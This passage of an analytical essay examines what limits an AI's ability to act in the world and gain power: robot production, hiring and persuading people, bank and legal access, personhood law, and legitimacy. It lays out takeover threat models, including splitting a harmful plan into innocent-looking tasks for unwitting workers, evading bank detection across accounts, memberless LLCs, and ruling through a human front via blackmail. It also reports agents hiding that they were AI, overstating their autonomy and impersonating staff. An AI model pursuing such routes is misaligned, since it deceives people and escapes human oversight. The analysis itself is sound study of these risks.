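The humanoid row most closely matches the question. Omdia's lower figure would add only half a doubling, so the exact starting number matters much less than the pace of growth. Waymo's fleet, which had 1,500 cars in May 2025, doubled in about nine months. The stock of industrial robots grew by only 9% in 2024. At that rate it would double every eight years and take 35 years to reach 100 million, despite its larger starting number.

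Exponential growth also means that most of the robots get built near the end. With yearly doubling, factories would have to build 50 million robots in the last year. The car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year, and a car weighs more than 20 times as much as a typical humanoid, so factories of the required size exist. But car factories took decades to build and rely on suppliers that developed over a century. A start-up can buy gears from existing makers to go from 1,000 robots to 2,000, but to go from 25 million to 50 million it would first have to build a gear industry.

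### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect growth to speed up once robots can do that building. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, set out the argument in *The industrial explosion* (2025). In the first stage, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. Human population growth then no longer limits the labour supply, and the stock of machines could double about once a year with existing physical technology. As production grows, experience makes each machine cheaper and faster to build. In the last stage, very small machines assemble products almost atom by atom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts explosive industrial growth once AI can replace human researchers.

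The second stage comes down to two rates. Let b be the amount of new machinery that each unit of existing machinery builds in a year, and d the fraction that wears out. Then

doubling time ≈ 0.69 ÷ (b − d)

If b is 0.9 and machines last five years on average, d is 0.2 and the stock doubles in about a year. If they last only two years, d is 0.5 and doubling takes 1.7 years. If b is 0.5 and machines last two years, the stock does not grow.

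In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that a software project needs new ideas to keep improving, and these may get harder to find, whereas twice as many factories can build twice as many new factories without any new ideas. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits from natural resources.

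Living things show that fast replication is physically possible. One reader of the Forethought essay pointed out that a fruit fly population can double its total weight every one to three days, and suggested growing biological robots that would not depend on global supply chains. Nobody has built such robots. Flies can replicate this quickly because their food comes ready made, while robots need inputs such as refined copper and computer chips.

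Energy would not be the first limit. If a robot uses 500 watts for 20 hours a day, 100 million of them would use about 365 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1% of the world's electricity. If the number of robots doubled ten more times, they would need about 12 times today's total electricity supply. Sunlight provides several thousand times the energy people now use, but an economy that doubled its energy use every week would reach that limit in about three months.

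Particular materials and components could run short much sooner. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected Tesla's humanoid robot programme. Robots might eventually dig new mines and refine the ore, but the first new mines would need permits and equipment before there were enough robots to help. Advanced chips pose a similar problem, since their factories take years to build and rely on machines that only a few companies can make. If robots made every part except the chips, and the supply of chips for robots grew by 20% a year, the number of robots could not keep doubling faster than every 3.8 years. Manufacturers could delay this limit by diverting chips from phones and cars.

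Robots seem further from doing maintenance than any other part of the work. Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs that today's robots can do little of, even in highly controlled settings. If each of 100 million robots needed one hour of human repair a week, they would need 2.5 million full-time technicians. That is manageable, but if the number of robots doubled every year, the number of technicians would have to double too, and training them takes time.

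Assembly is not much closer. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to help build its robots, but these are scripted machines making familiar products in a factory that people designed. Rivière and Denain put assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest category because the closest demonstration was a robot that positioned one kind of plank while a person drove the screws.

Proponents can reply that these obstacles are temporary, and that far more capable AI would design robots that are easier to build and repair. This seems right about many of the obstacles. Designers could also change products and factories to suit robots, so the explosion does not require a robot that can do everything a person can. But every essential step would still have to speed up, including the ones robots do worst. The argument is strongest as a description of what could happen once robots can run a whole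 supply chain. It is a much weaker guide to how long reaching that point will take, and the tests of 2026 suggest that dexterity and repair will be among the last abilities robots acquire.

The actuator bottleneck is *loosening* for an AI with an operator. It is largely gone for many networked machines and some kinds of warehouse work, and driverless taxis operate at scale in a limited number of cities, but it still binds for varied manual work in unfamiliar places. The bottleneck is *binding* for an AI acting alone. No known system has obtained a robot, housed it and kept it running without people, and better control software would not give it a workshop or spare parts. This rating could change quickly if such an AI learned to hijack networked machines and keep control of them, though for most kinds of work it would still depend on their owners to charge and repair them.

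## People as the hands of an AI: hiring and persuasion

People can already do the repairs, assembly and varied manual work that robots do worst. An AI that could pay or persuade enough of them would not have to wait for 100 million robots. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* opens with a common doubt about AI takeover, “How could they possibly take over the world if they’re just chatbots?”, and then describes a shop managed by a language model. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) suggests more generally that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies, for instance by paying or deceiving them.

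To use people this way, an AI needs money or a persuasive case, instructions that a stranger can follow, and some way to check whether the job was done. The workers must also either not mind working for an AI or not know that they are. Better reasoning improves the instructions and the persuasion, but an AI that hires workers still needs money to pay them every week.

### Andon Market

The fullest test is a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to a Claude-based agent called Luna, and told it to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna later told a reporter that it had signed the lease. But a person had to sign it, because the law required an ink signature and a notary, according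 to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* The rent totals $270,000 over the three years, far more than Luna's budget, so the landlord was presumably relying on Andon Labs.

Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. It interviewed about 20 of the more than 100 applicants by video call with its camera off and hired two of them, or three according to later reports. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their wages.

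Luna told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that disclosure would “likely deter good applicants”. It also hired a local artist to paint a mural. The artist, who at first did not know who the client was, told NBC News that the experience was demoralising and felt a bit like a scam, but finished the job. So an AI can hire people who mind working for one, if they want the money enough. Luna's hires may have been more willing to accept because an established company was paying.

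Luna was worse at organising people than at finding them. It booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday without checking whether its human contact was free. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it misread a menu. Within two weeks of opening, its scheduling mistakes had closed the shop for three days. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to pass physical tasks to the staff or "the Board". This is weak evidence that Luna worked independently, since it had also claimed to sign the lease. NBC News reports that people still approved large purchases.

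### The first dismissal

Luna could watch the staff through still images from a security camera. When it saw one of them using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the rules in the employee handbook. Getting people to follow instructions was harder. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes an employee who asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee went anyway.

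The same employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and sometimes left the shop closed for hours. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had disappeared from the agent's memory. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months without going further.

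In August, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna still recommended only a formal warning at first, then agreed to dismissal after more prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had suggested a person hold the conversation with the employee.

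Much of this failure looks cognitive. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. It is less clear whether a better model would have raised the matter without a reminder. Reports differ on whether Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the newer Opus 4.8 by then.

One of the remaining staff told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, under “a damn near non-entity”. He worried more that the shop wasn't making money. It lost $13,000 in about its first two weeks and had still not made a profit by mid-August. Two full-time employees at an average of $23 an hour cost about $8,000 a month, so wages and rent together come to roughly $15,500. If half the price of each item goes to the supplier, the shop has to sell more than $1,000 of goods a day to cover these two costs alone.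 In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected a profit within three months. The founders doubted this, but thought later models might make the shop profitable before the lease ran out.

### Andon Café

Mona, the AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini. After receiving the lease, Mona drew up a list of tasks that included registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. It then hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, for the first two weeks. Mona also made deals with a customer, who paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up, which paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months.

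Revenue is a poor measure of profit, however. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of goods, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista came in on a day off to receive one of them at 5 a.m. Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove.

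The people around these agents made up for many such mistakes. Mona also used employees' identities as well as their labour, impersonating two of them in emails to city regulators. Andon Labs' co-founder told Lichtenberg that the café later passed a Swedish labour inspection, but the company had its own staff and was legally responsible for the workers, so the result is a poor guide to what Mona could have achieved alone.

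### Marketplaces for agents

Luna found workers through ordinary websites. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs directly through software and pay in stablecoins. It soon advertised a very large number of sign-ups, but these show only that many people would consider the work.

Security researchers examined 303 jobs on the site and found that 99 came through the channels built for software. People probably posted the others through the website. Even a job that software posts may have a person behind it. A reporter for the technology magazine Wired looked for work there for two days and earned nothing. One offer, to deliver flowers to Anthropic, was marketing for an AI start-up.

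This is weak evidence of a working labour market, because posted jobs may never be completed. It does show that the technical step is easy, since an agent with money can reach willing strangers in minutes. The harder parts are describing the job, checking the work and having the money.

### Changing minds

An AI might persuade people to work for it instead of paying them. The largest experiment on AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 40% more than reading a short message by the same model did. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but it made many factual claims, nearly a third of which were inaccurate. When the researchers contacted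 some of the GPT-4o participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the same method moved opposition voters about ten points.

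None of these people had to do anything afterwards. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested something closer to a real decision in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Some of the 1,242 participants took a quiz that paid for right answers, while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person argued for a particular answer. Quiz takers followed Claude about eight percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, even though the humans earned a bonus for succeeding. Some of the recommended answers were wrong, so following the advice could cost quiz takers money, but only a little.

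In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions directly, in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by almost 20 percentage points. This is a large effect, but signing a petition takes seconds. More importantly, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most action. A model's success at changing opinions is therefore a poor predictor of whether it could persuade someone to deliver a parcel across town or break the law.

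All these participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time. When the business agents emailed strangers, most ignored them.

But an AI does not have to persuade the average person. If one person in 10,000 would run a strange errand for a chatbot, a million conversations would find 100 of them. Some people will go much further. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot companion that encouraged him. The plan was his own, so the case does not show that a chatbot can recruit an assassin, but it does show that measuring average effects from short conversations misses what may happen to a few vulnerable people over weeks. A company with a popular chatbot already has the millions of conversations needed to find such people, whereas an AI acting alone would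 first have to find an audience.

### A job in harmless pieces

People might refuse to help with a harmful plan if they understood it, so an AI could divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. To bug an office, for example, it could have one person buy a desk lamp, another fit a recorder inside, believing the lamp is a film prop, and a courier deliver it as a gift.

Human organisers have used unwitting people in this way. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were filming a prank show, and Malaysia later dropped the murder charges against both. But the women had rehearsed with their recruiters, and prosecutors said men at the airport had put the poison on the women's hands. The organisers could keep the women ignorant because people who knew the plan were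 there to coordinate the attack.

An AI without trusted accomplices would have to make the last step look innocent too, and it would have to cope with unreliable workers. If a plan has ten pieces and each worker completes theirs correctly 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 35% of the time. Hiring two independent workers for every piece raises this to 90%. But if each worker has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, the chance of at least one report rises from 18% to 33%. A more capable AI could improve both figures by writing clearer instructions and dividing the plan more cleverly, but hiring backup workers would still cost more money and create more witnesses.

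Checking each piece separately does little to expose such a plan. The security researchers found that simple screening rules could catch many openly abusive jobs on RentAHuman, such as requests to impersonate someone, but such rules would not flag an order for a desk lamp. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Honest workers also offer little protection if they have no reason to ask questions. Telling them that the client is an AI might make them more careful, but the mural suggests that many would carry on.

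The plan is much easier to spot for anyone who can see the separate jobs together. A bank may notice one account paying for all of them, a marketplace can compare jobs from the same client, and the company that runs the model may have the whole plan in its records. An AI could spread the work over several accounts and services, though each may require its own proof of identity. Odd behaviour can also expose the AI. The muralist found out about Luna by becoming suspicious and confronting it. After a crime, police can work backwards from the people who carried it out, as they did within days in Kuala Lumpur. That may be too late to stop a single attack, but it makes a long campaign much harder to sustain.

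For an AI with an operator, the limit on acting through people is *loosening*. Agents already recruit and direct workers for ordinary jobs, but people still sign leases, handle dismissals and fix schedules that go wrong. For an AI acting alone, the limit is *binding*, mainly because it has no dependable income to pay workers. This rating is less certain than the one for robots, because a small errand takes only a message and a few dollars in stablecoins. An AI that had stolen or been given some money could probably get one done, and the worker might never find out who the client was.

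## Institutional access: accounts, credentials, licences and legal standing

The law requires banks to find out who their clients are, whereas a stranger paid a few dollars to run an errand may not care. Notaries, pharmacies and tax offices have duties similar to those of banks. An AI might therefore make an excellent decision about a company's savings and still be unable to transfer the money.

### From a decision to an official act

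Several layers lie between a decision and an act that other people treat as official. An identity check establishes who someone is, usually once and from documents. A credential, such as a password or a signing key, lets that person prove later that they are the same customer. Permissions determine what each user may do, so a bookkeeper may be able to view an account but not make payments from it. A contract binds the customer and the institution to agreed terms. Some acts also require a licence because the law reserves them for qualified people. Liability rules determine who pays if an act causes harm.

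Opening a bank account for a small American company shows which of these layers need a human. Lawyers distinguish natural persons (human beings) from legal persons such as companies, which can legally own property, sign contracts and go to court.

| Step | Who has to do it | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a name and draft the company's rules | anyone | all of it |
| File the formation papers | a natural or legal person | fill in the form |
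| Provide an address for lawsuits and official letters | a natural or legal person in the state | sort the scanned letters |
| Get a federal tax number | the company, naming a natural person as responsible | fill in the form |
| Pass the bank's identity check | the company and at least one natural person who runs it | collect the documents |
| Accept the bank's terms | the company, through someone with authority to bind it | compare the terms of several banks |
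| Log in and pay bills | whoever holds the credentials | all of it |

The identity check follows a federal rule, in force since 2018, that requires the bank to identify every individual who owns at least a quarter of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Even a company with no owner that large has to name somebody who runs it.

A more capable model would not meet the requirements in the middle of the table any faster, because the forms require a date of birth and a home address, and it has neither. It could invent them, as human fraudsters do, though models from early 2025 struggled with identity checks in RepliBench.

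If an agent has a human operator, the steps that require a person may take a few hours, and most happen only once. After that, the agent needs only the credentials, which it can use thousands of times. The operator has to return when a step requires a particular person's signature, as the lease of Andon Market did.

Most everyday contracts have no such requirement. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 American states have adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knows about it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

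A company can be liable for its AI system's mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. If an AI acting alone had given the same advice, the passenger would have had nobody to sue. That gives landlords and banks a good reason to refuse to deal with such a system.

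### Legal personality

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person, so an AI cannot own a bank account even if it controls every payment. Lawmakers could change this. Michael Froomkin, a law professor quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, says the law treats corporations as persons because this is convenient for things like making contracts and owning property. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering legal status as "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the European Commission never proposed it.

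Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban in March by 94 votes to 2. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient, and James (2026) reports a similar plan in Kentucky in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

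The sponsors have various motives. Tammy Nichols, who proposed Idaho's law, said, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences" (quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*). Tennessee's sponsors pointed to robots that companies had appointed as chief executives (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

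Maynard's worry seems the most practical. If a self-driving car were a legal person with no savings, it could owe an injured pedestrian a million dollars and never pay. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer SAN interviewed, notes that one legal person can already own another, and that the law has rules on when the owner is liable for what the other does. Courts might therefore be able to hold the car's maker liable, but the pedestrian would have a harder case than under present law.

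Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects that none of the bans expires or provides for a review if the science of AI consciousness changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

For now the bans change little, because AI systems did not have legal personality before them. They mainly stop a court or an agency from granting it later. They also leave an AI agent free to act for a company, since the company is then the legal person.

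### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software may not need legal personality if it can control a company that has it. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American type of company whose owners are its "members". It has four steps:

1. A person founds an LLC as its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
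3. The founder transfers the program to the company.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

If a program's decisions determine what an LLC does, the LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue, even though the program is not a legal person.

One obstacle is a model law, adopted by many states, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because it is not on the model law's list of rules that founders may not change. Another suggestion is for two such LLCs to own each other, so that each has a member.

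Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that the legislators never meant to allow such companies. His argument seems likely to persuade a judge, because the 90 days make much more sense as time for a dead owner's heirs to take over than as permission for a company to do without people. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, disagreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He thought such companies were possible, and dangerous because nobody can imprison a program and states that compete for company registrations have little reason to ask who is in control.

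No court is known to have ruled on an LLC of this kind. A 2021 Wyoming law comes closest to the idea by letting software manage certain LLCs, but those LLCs have members.

The new bans do not clearly prevent Bayern's method. Tennessee's definition should stop a program from being a member of a company, but Bayern's company has no members. A Utah statute (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI, and its definition of personhood includes the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual". Yet a Utah official who registered Bayern's company would be recognising an LLC, as officials routinely do. The statute might still give a sceptical judge another reason to reject the arrangement.

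Banks could be a bigger obstacle than judges. A company with no people in it cannot give a bank the name of the individual who runs it. The founder might open the account before resigning, but the bank could close it after learning that the founder had left. Paying someone to pose as the manager would get around this, as it does for some shell companies today. That person could then probably empty the account, and the program would have to rely on them not to.

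### Agents in customers' bank accounts

An agent can use a bank account without a company of its own if a bank customer gives it their password. In October 2026, this practice caused a public dispute between American banks and the makers of AI agents.

Meta's Muse, launched in September, could read a user's balances and investments through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps with the customer's consent. Some people shared their own logins with agents. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not give just any outside agent access. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank was blocking some services that use shared credentials and let agents move money. They warned that customers could be liable if an agent with their login did something they did not want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services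 That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab took the same position within a week. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. More than 10 million people had set up Muse, so either few of them tried it at Schwab or many attempts went unnoticed.

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 22 October that major banks had found unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents.

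The claim that agents use customers' credentials is much better supported than the claim that they act independently. JPMorgan had already said publicly that agents were using customers' credentials, and Mills told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that in many cases customers had handed over a username or password. The evidence for independent action came from unnamed sources, who also said that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed what an agent did. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and EconoTimes points out that Axios did not say every bank it named had confirmed an incident.

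Banks struggle to tell whether a customer authorised an agent's payment. If an agent logs in with the right password and transfers $2,000, the customer may have asked for exactly that, or may have said something vague like "sort out my bills". The agent may have misunderstood, or a criminal may have tampered with its instructions. All of these can leave the same record at the bank. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders warned in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. These controls look for signs that someone other than the customer is logging in, and an agent may show those signs even when the customer sent it.

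It is also unclear who would bear a loss caused by an AI agent. American rules protect customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but not against transfers by a person they gave their login to, unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer use it. An agent is not legally a person, though the company that runs it is, and courts do not seem to have settled how the rule applies to agents.

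Mills reports that most banks are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act on it. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already work this way. The app usually receives its own restricted credential, which the bank can cancel without locking out the customer. These restrictions apply the principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Some institutions allow more. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Scalable Capital, a German bank, has let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok prepare trades since August. The user must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* (Yang) describes American banks that are more open than JPMorgan. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. Meta and the software company Sierra are working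 on a protocol called Poppy, which would let an agent identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. Like the signed mandates for agent payments, it could give a bank a record of what the customer had allowed.

Big banks may have a commercial motive, as well as a security one, for blocking outside agents. JPMorgan is building its own Smart Cash service to move customers' money automatically, and an outside agent might move the same money to a rival that pays more interest. If so, the blocks could remain after the security problem is solved, unless customers start leaving for banks that allow their agents.

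The dispute shows that users can give an AI access to their accounts against an institution's wishes. Sharing a password takes seconds, and the bank may not notice. But either the customer or the bank can withdraw the access, and a large bank that learns to recognise an agent can shut it out of millions of accounts at once.

### Prescribing in stages

Utah has granted access more gradually, in medicine. American states reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so a pharmacy will not dispense a prescription-only acne cream on a chatbot's recommendation. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the conditions reported that month by the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for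 the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

The first 500 cases provide useful but limited evidence. If the physicians found no serious errors among them, one could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but six serious errors in every thousand prescriptions would be far too many for a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can kill. The weekly sample will also miss most rare mistakes. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions and 1% contain an error, the chance of finding one that week is only 18%.

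The AI itself does not hold a licence. Utah can make exceptions for AI use through a "regulatory mitigation agreement" (Utah Legislature, 2024), which lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might hinder it. The terms can include lower fines or time to fix a problem before any penalty. The participant has to be a person, which in practice usually means a company. In the same year, Utah barred AI from legal personhood and provided for these exceptions to help companies use it. The two measures are compatible because a state can let an AI's decisions take effect while keeping a company answerable for them.

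### Breaking in

An AI can also take access that nobody has given it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Nobody was actively defending the network either, so the result doesn't show how often the models would succeed against alert defenders. Attacks also happen outside tests. Hong cites a security group's account of a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000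 credit card records from two of them.

Gaining access to a system does not give an intruder lasting authority in it. In 2016 thieves used stolen credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York payment orders for almost $1 billion in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. Banks stopped most of the payments, and about $20 million that had reached Sri Lanka was returned. But $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

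The thieves could keep whatever they moved out of reach before anyone noticed. But a land title or company registration is valuable only while other people recognise it. If an intruder changes the name in a land register, the owner can complain and a court can order the registrar to change it back. An AI hidden in a company's email system could send orders in the director's name, and employees might obey for months. They would think they were obeying the director, however, and would probably stop once they learned the truth. To stay in charge after that, the AI would need them to accept its authority.

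The access bottleneck is *loosening* for an AI with an operator. It is largely gone for routine payments and contracts in the operator's name, since agents already make them with credentials that a person has set up. It still binds where the law requires a particular person's signature or a licence, and large American banks now refuse to let customers' outside agents move money. The bottleneck is *binding* for an AI acting alone, which cannot honestly pass an identity check. Even Bayern's company would need a human founder and a person to name at the bank. Stolen access could give the AI money or data, but probably not a lasting position. It might do better to find one person willing to open accounts for it, since many bank customers have already given an agent their passwords.

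## Legitimacy: when people accept a decision as binding

Employees who obey an email forged in their director's name do so because they accept the director's right to give them orders. That acceptance is legitimacy, and it extends to decisions people dislike. Football players who are sure a penalty was a mistake still let the other side take the kick.

Legitimacy therefore differs from popularity and from trust in someone's judgement. Someone may rely on a chatbot's advice about their diet without feeling bound to follow it. Legitimacy also differs from access, since a spectator who grabbed the referee's whistle could stop play for a moment but could not award a penalty.

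### Weber, Raz and Arendt

Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. In *Economy and Society*, he wrote that people may obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or helplessness, but that rulers rarely rely on these alone and also try to convince people that their authority is valid. This belief may rest on tradition, as with a hereditary king, on devotion to an exceptional leader, or on rules about who may decide what. Taxpayers obey a tax inspector because of such rules, and would owe the same sum if another inspector took over. Even a brutal government is legitimate in Weber's sense if its subjects think it has the right to rule.

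In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is normally justified if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, better than they would by deciding for themselves. Hikers crossing a glacier, for example, have reason to avoid the crevasses. If a guide is better at this than they are, they should follow the guide even where the route looks wrong to them, because hikers who overrule the guide whenever they disagree gain little from having one. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. He also thought that a government could hardly be justified unless people mostly obeyed it, because otherwise it could not coordinate them.

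If an AI wrote better traffic rules than any council, drivers might have good reason to follow them, as Raz requires, and still ignore them. A chatbot that gave its devoted followers terrible advice would have authority in Weber's sense but no justification in Raz's. Weber's sense matters more for what an AI can get done, because people act on their beliefs about an authority, whether or not those beliefs are right.

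Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1970) explains why acceptance might matter even to a tyrant. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only while the group holds together, whereas violence relies on instruments. One gunman can make a crowd lie down, but a government with only guns would still need people to carry them, and those people would need some reason to obey other than being threatened with guns themselves. The one exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, which she wrote might let a single person kill anyone at the push of a button without others' cooperation.

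### The argument that legitimacy is a hard limit

These ideas suggest an argument that no AI could rule for long, however capable it was:

1. Lasting rule over many people requires many of them to cooperate.
2. They will keep cooperating only if they accept the ruler's authority.
3. People do not accept an AI's authority, and greater capability will not change that.

Rulers need cooperation today because every state depends on electricians, clerks and police officers, whom robots cannot yet replace. Better machines could end that dependence, as Arendt's exception shows. An AI that wanted to destroy a city, or to take its money and leave, would need far less cooperation than one that wanted to rule it.

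Cooperation may not need everyone's acceptance. Slavery lasted for centuries although few slaves can have thought it rightful. It did need the masters to cooperate with each other and with the officials who caught runaways. So when a ruler relies on coercion, the only people who have to accept the ruler may be those who do the coercing. Weber likewise thought a ruler's relationship with the administrative staff was especially important.

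People can also obey out of habit rather than belief. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window without believing it, because everyone does and refusing would cause trouble. Czechoslovakia's communist government lasted about 40 years with many subjects like him, though it also had Soviet military support. It collapsed within weeks in 1989, once people saw others refusing, which suggests that rule without acceptance is possible but fragile.

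People may cooperate with a system simply because they depend on it. Drivers follow a navigation app without thinking it has a right to direct them. If a hospital could no longer manage its medicines without an AI, the pharmacists would probably carry out the AI's orders even if they resented them. They would also have a strong motive to replace it, so dependence works best for a system that is hard to replace.

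An AI that ruled through a human front might not need people to accept its own authority. The Hōjō family governed medieval Japan for more than a century as regents for shoguns, some of them children, who held office in the emperor's name. The arrangement was no secret, so a front can work even when the important people see through it. But the Hōjō had land and warriors, whereas an AI acting alone would have to keep its front cooperating through money, blackmail or good advice, and the front could disown it at any time. An adviser also has less power than a regent. When Sweden's prime minister said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion, critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, but he was free to ignore its answers.

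The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that an AI would need enough willing people to do whatever its machines could not, or a human front whom such people accept, if it wanted to rule for long. Better reasoning alone could not secure that support now, but the AI would need less of it as machines took over more work.

### Borrowed authority

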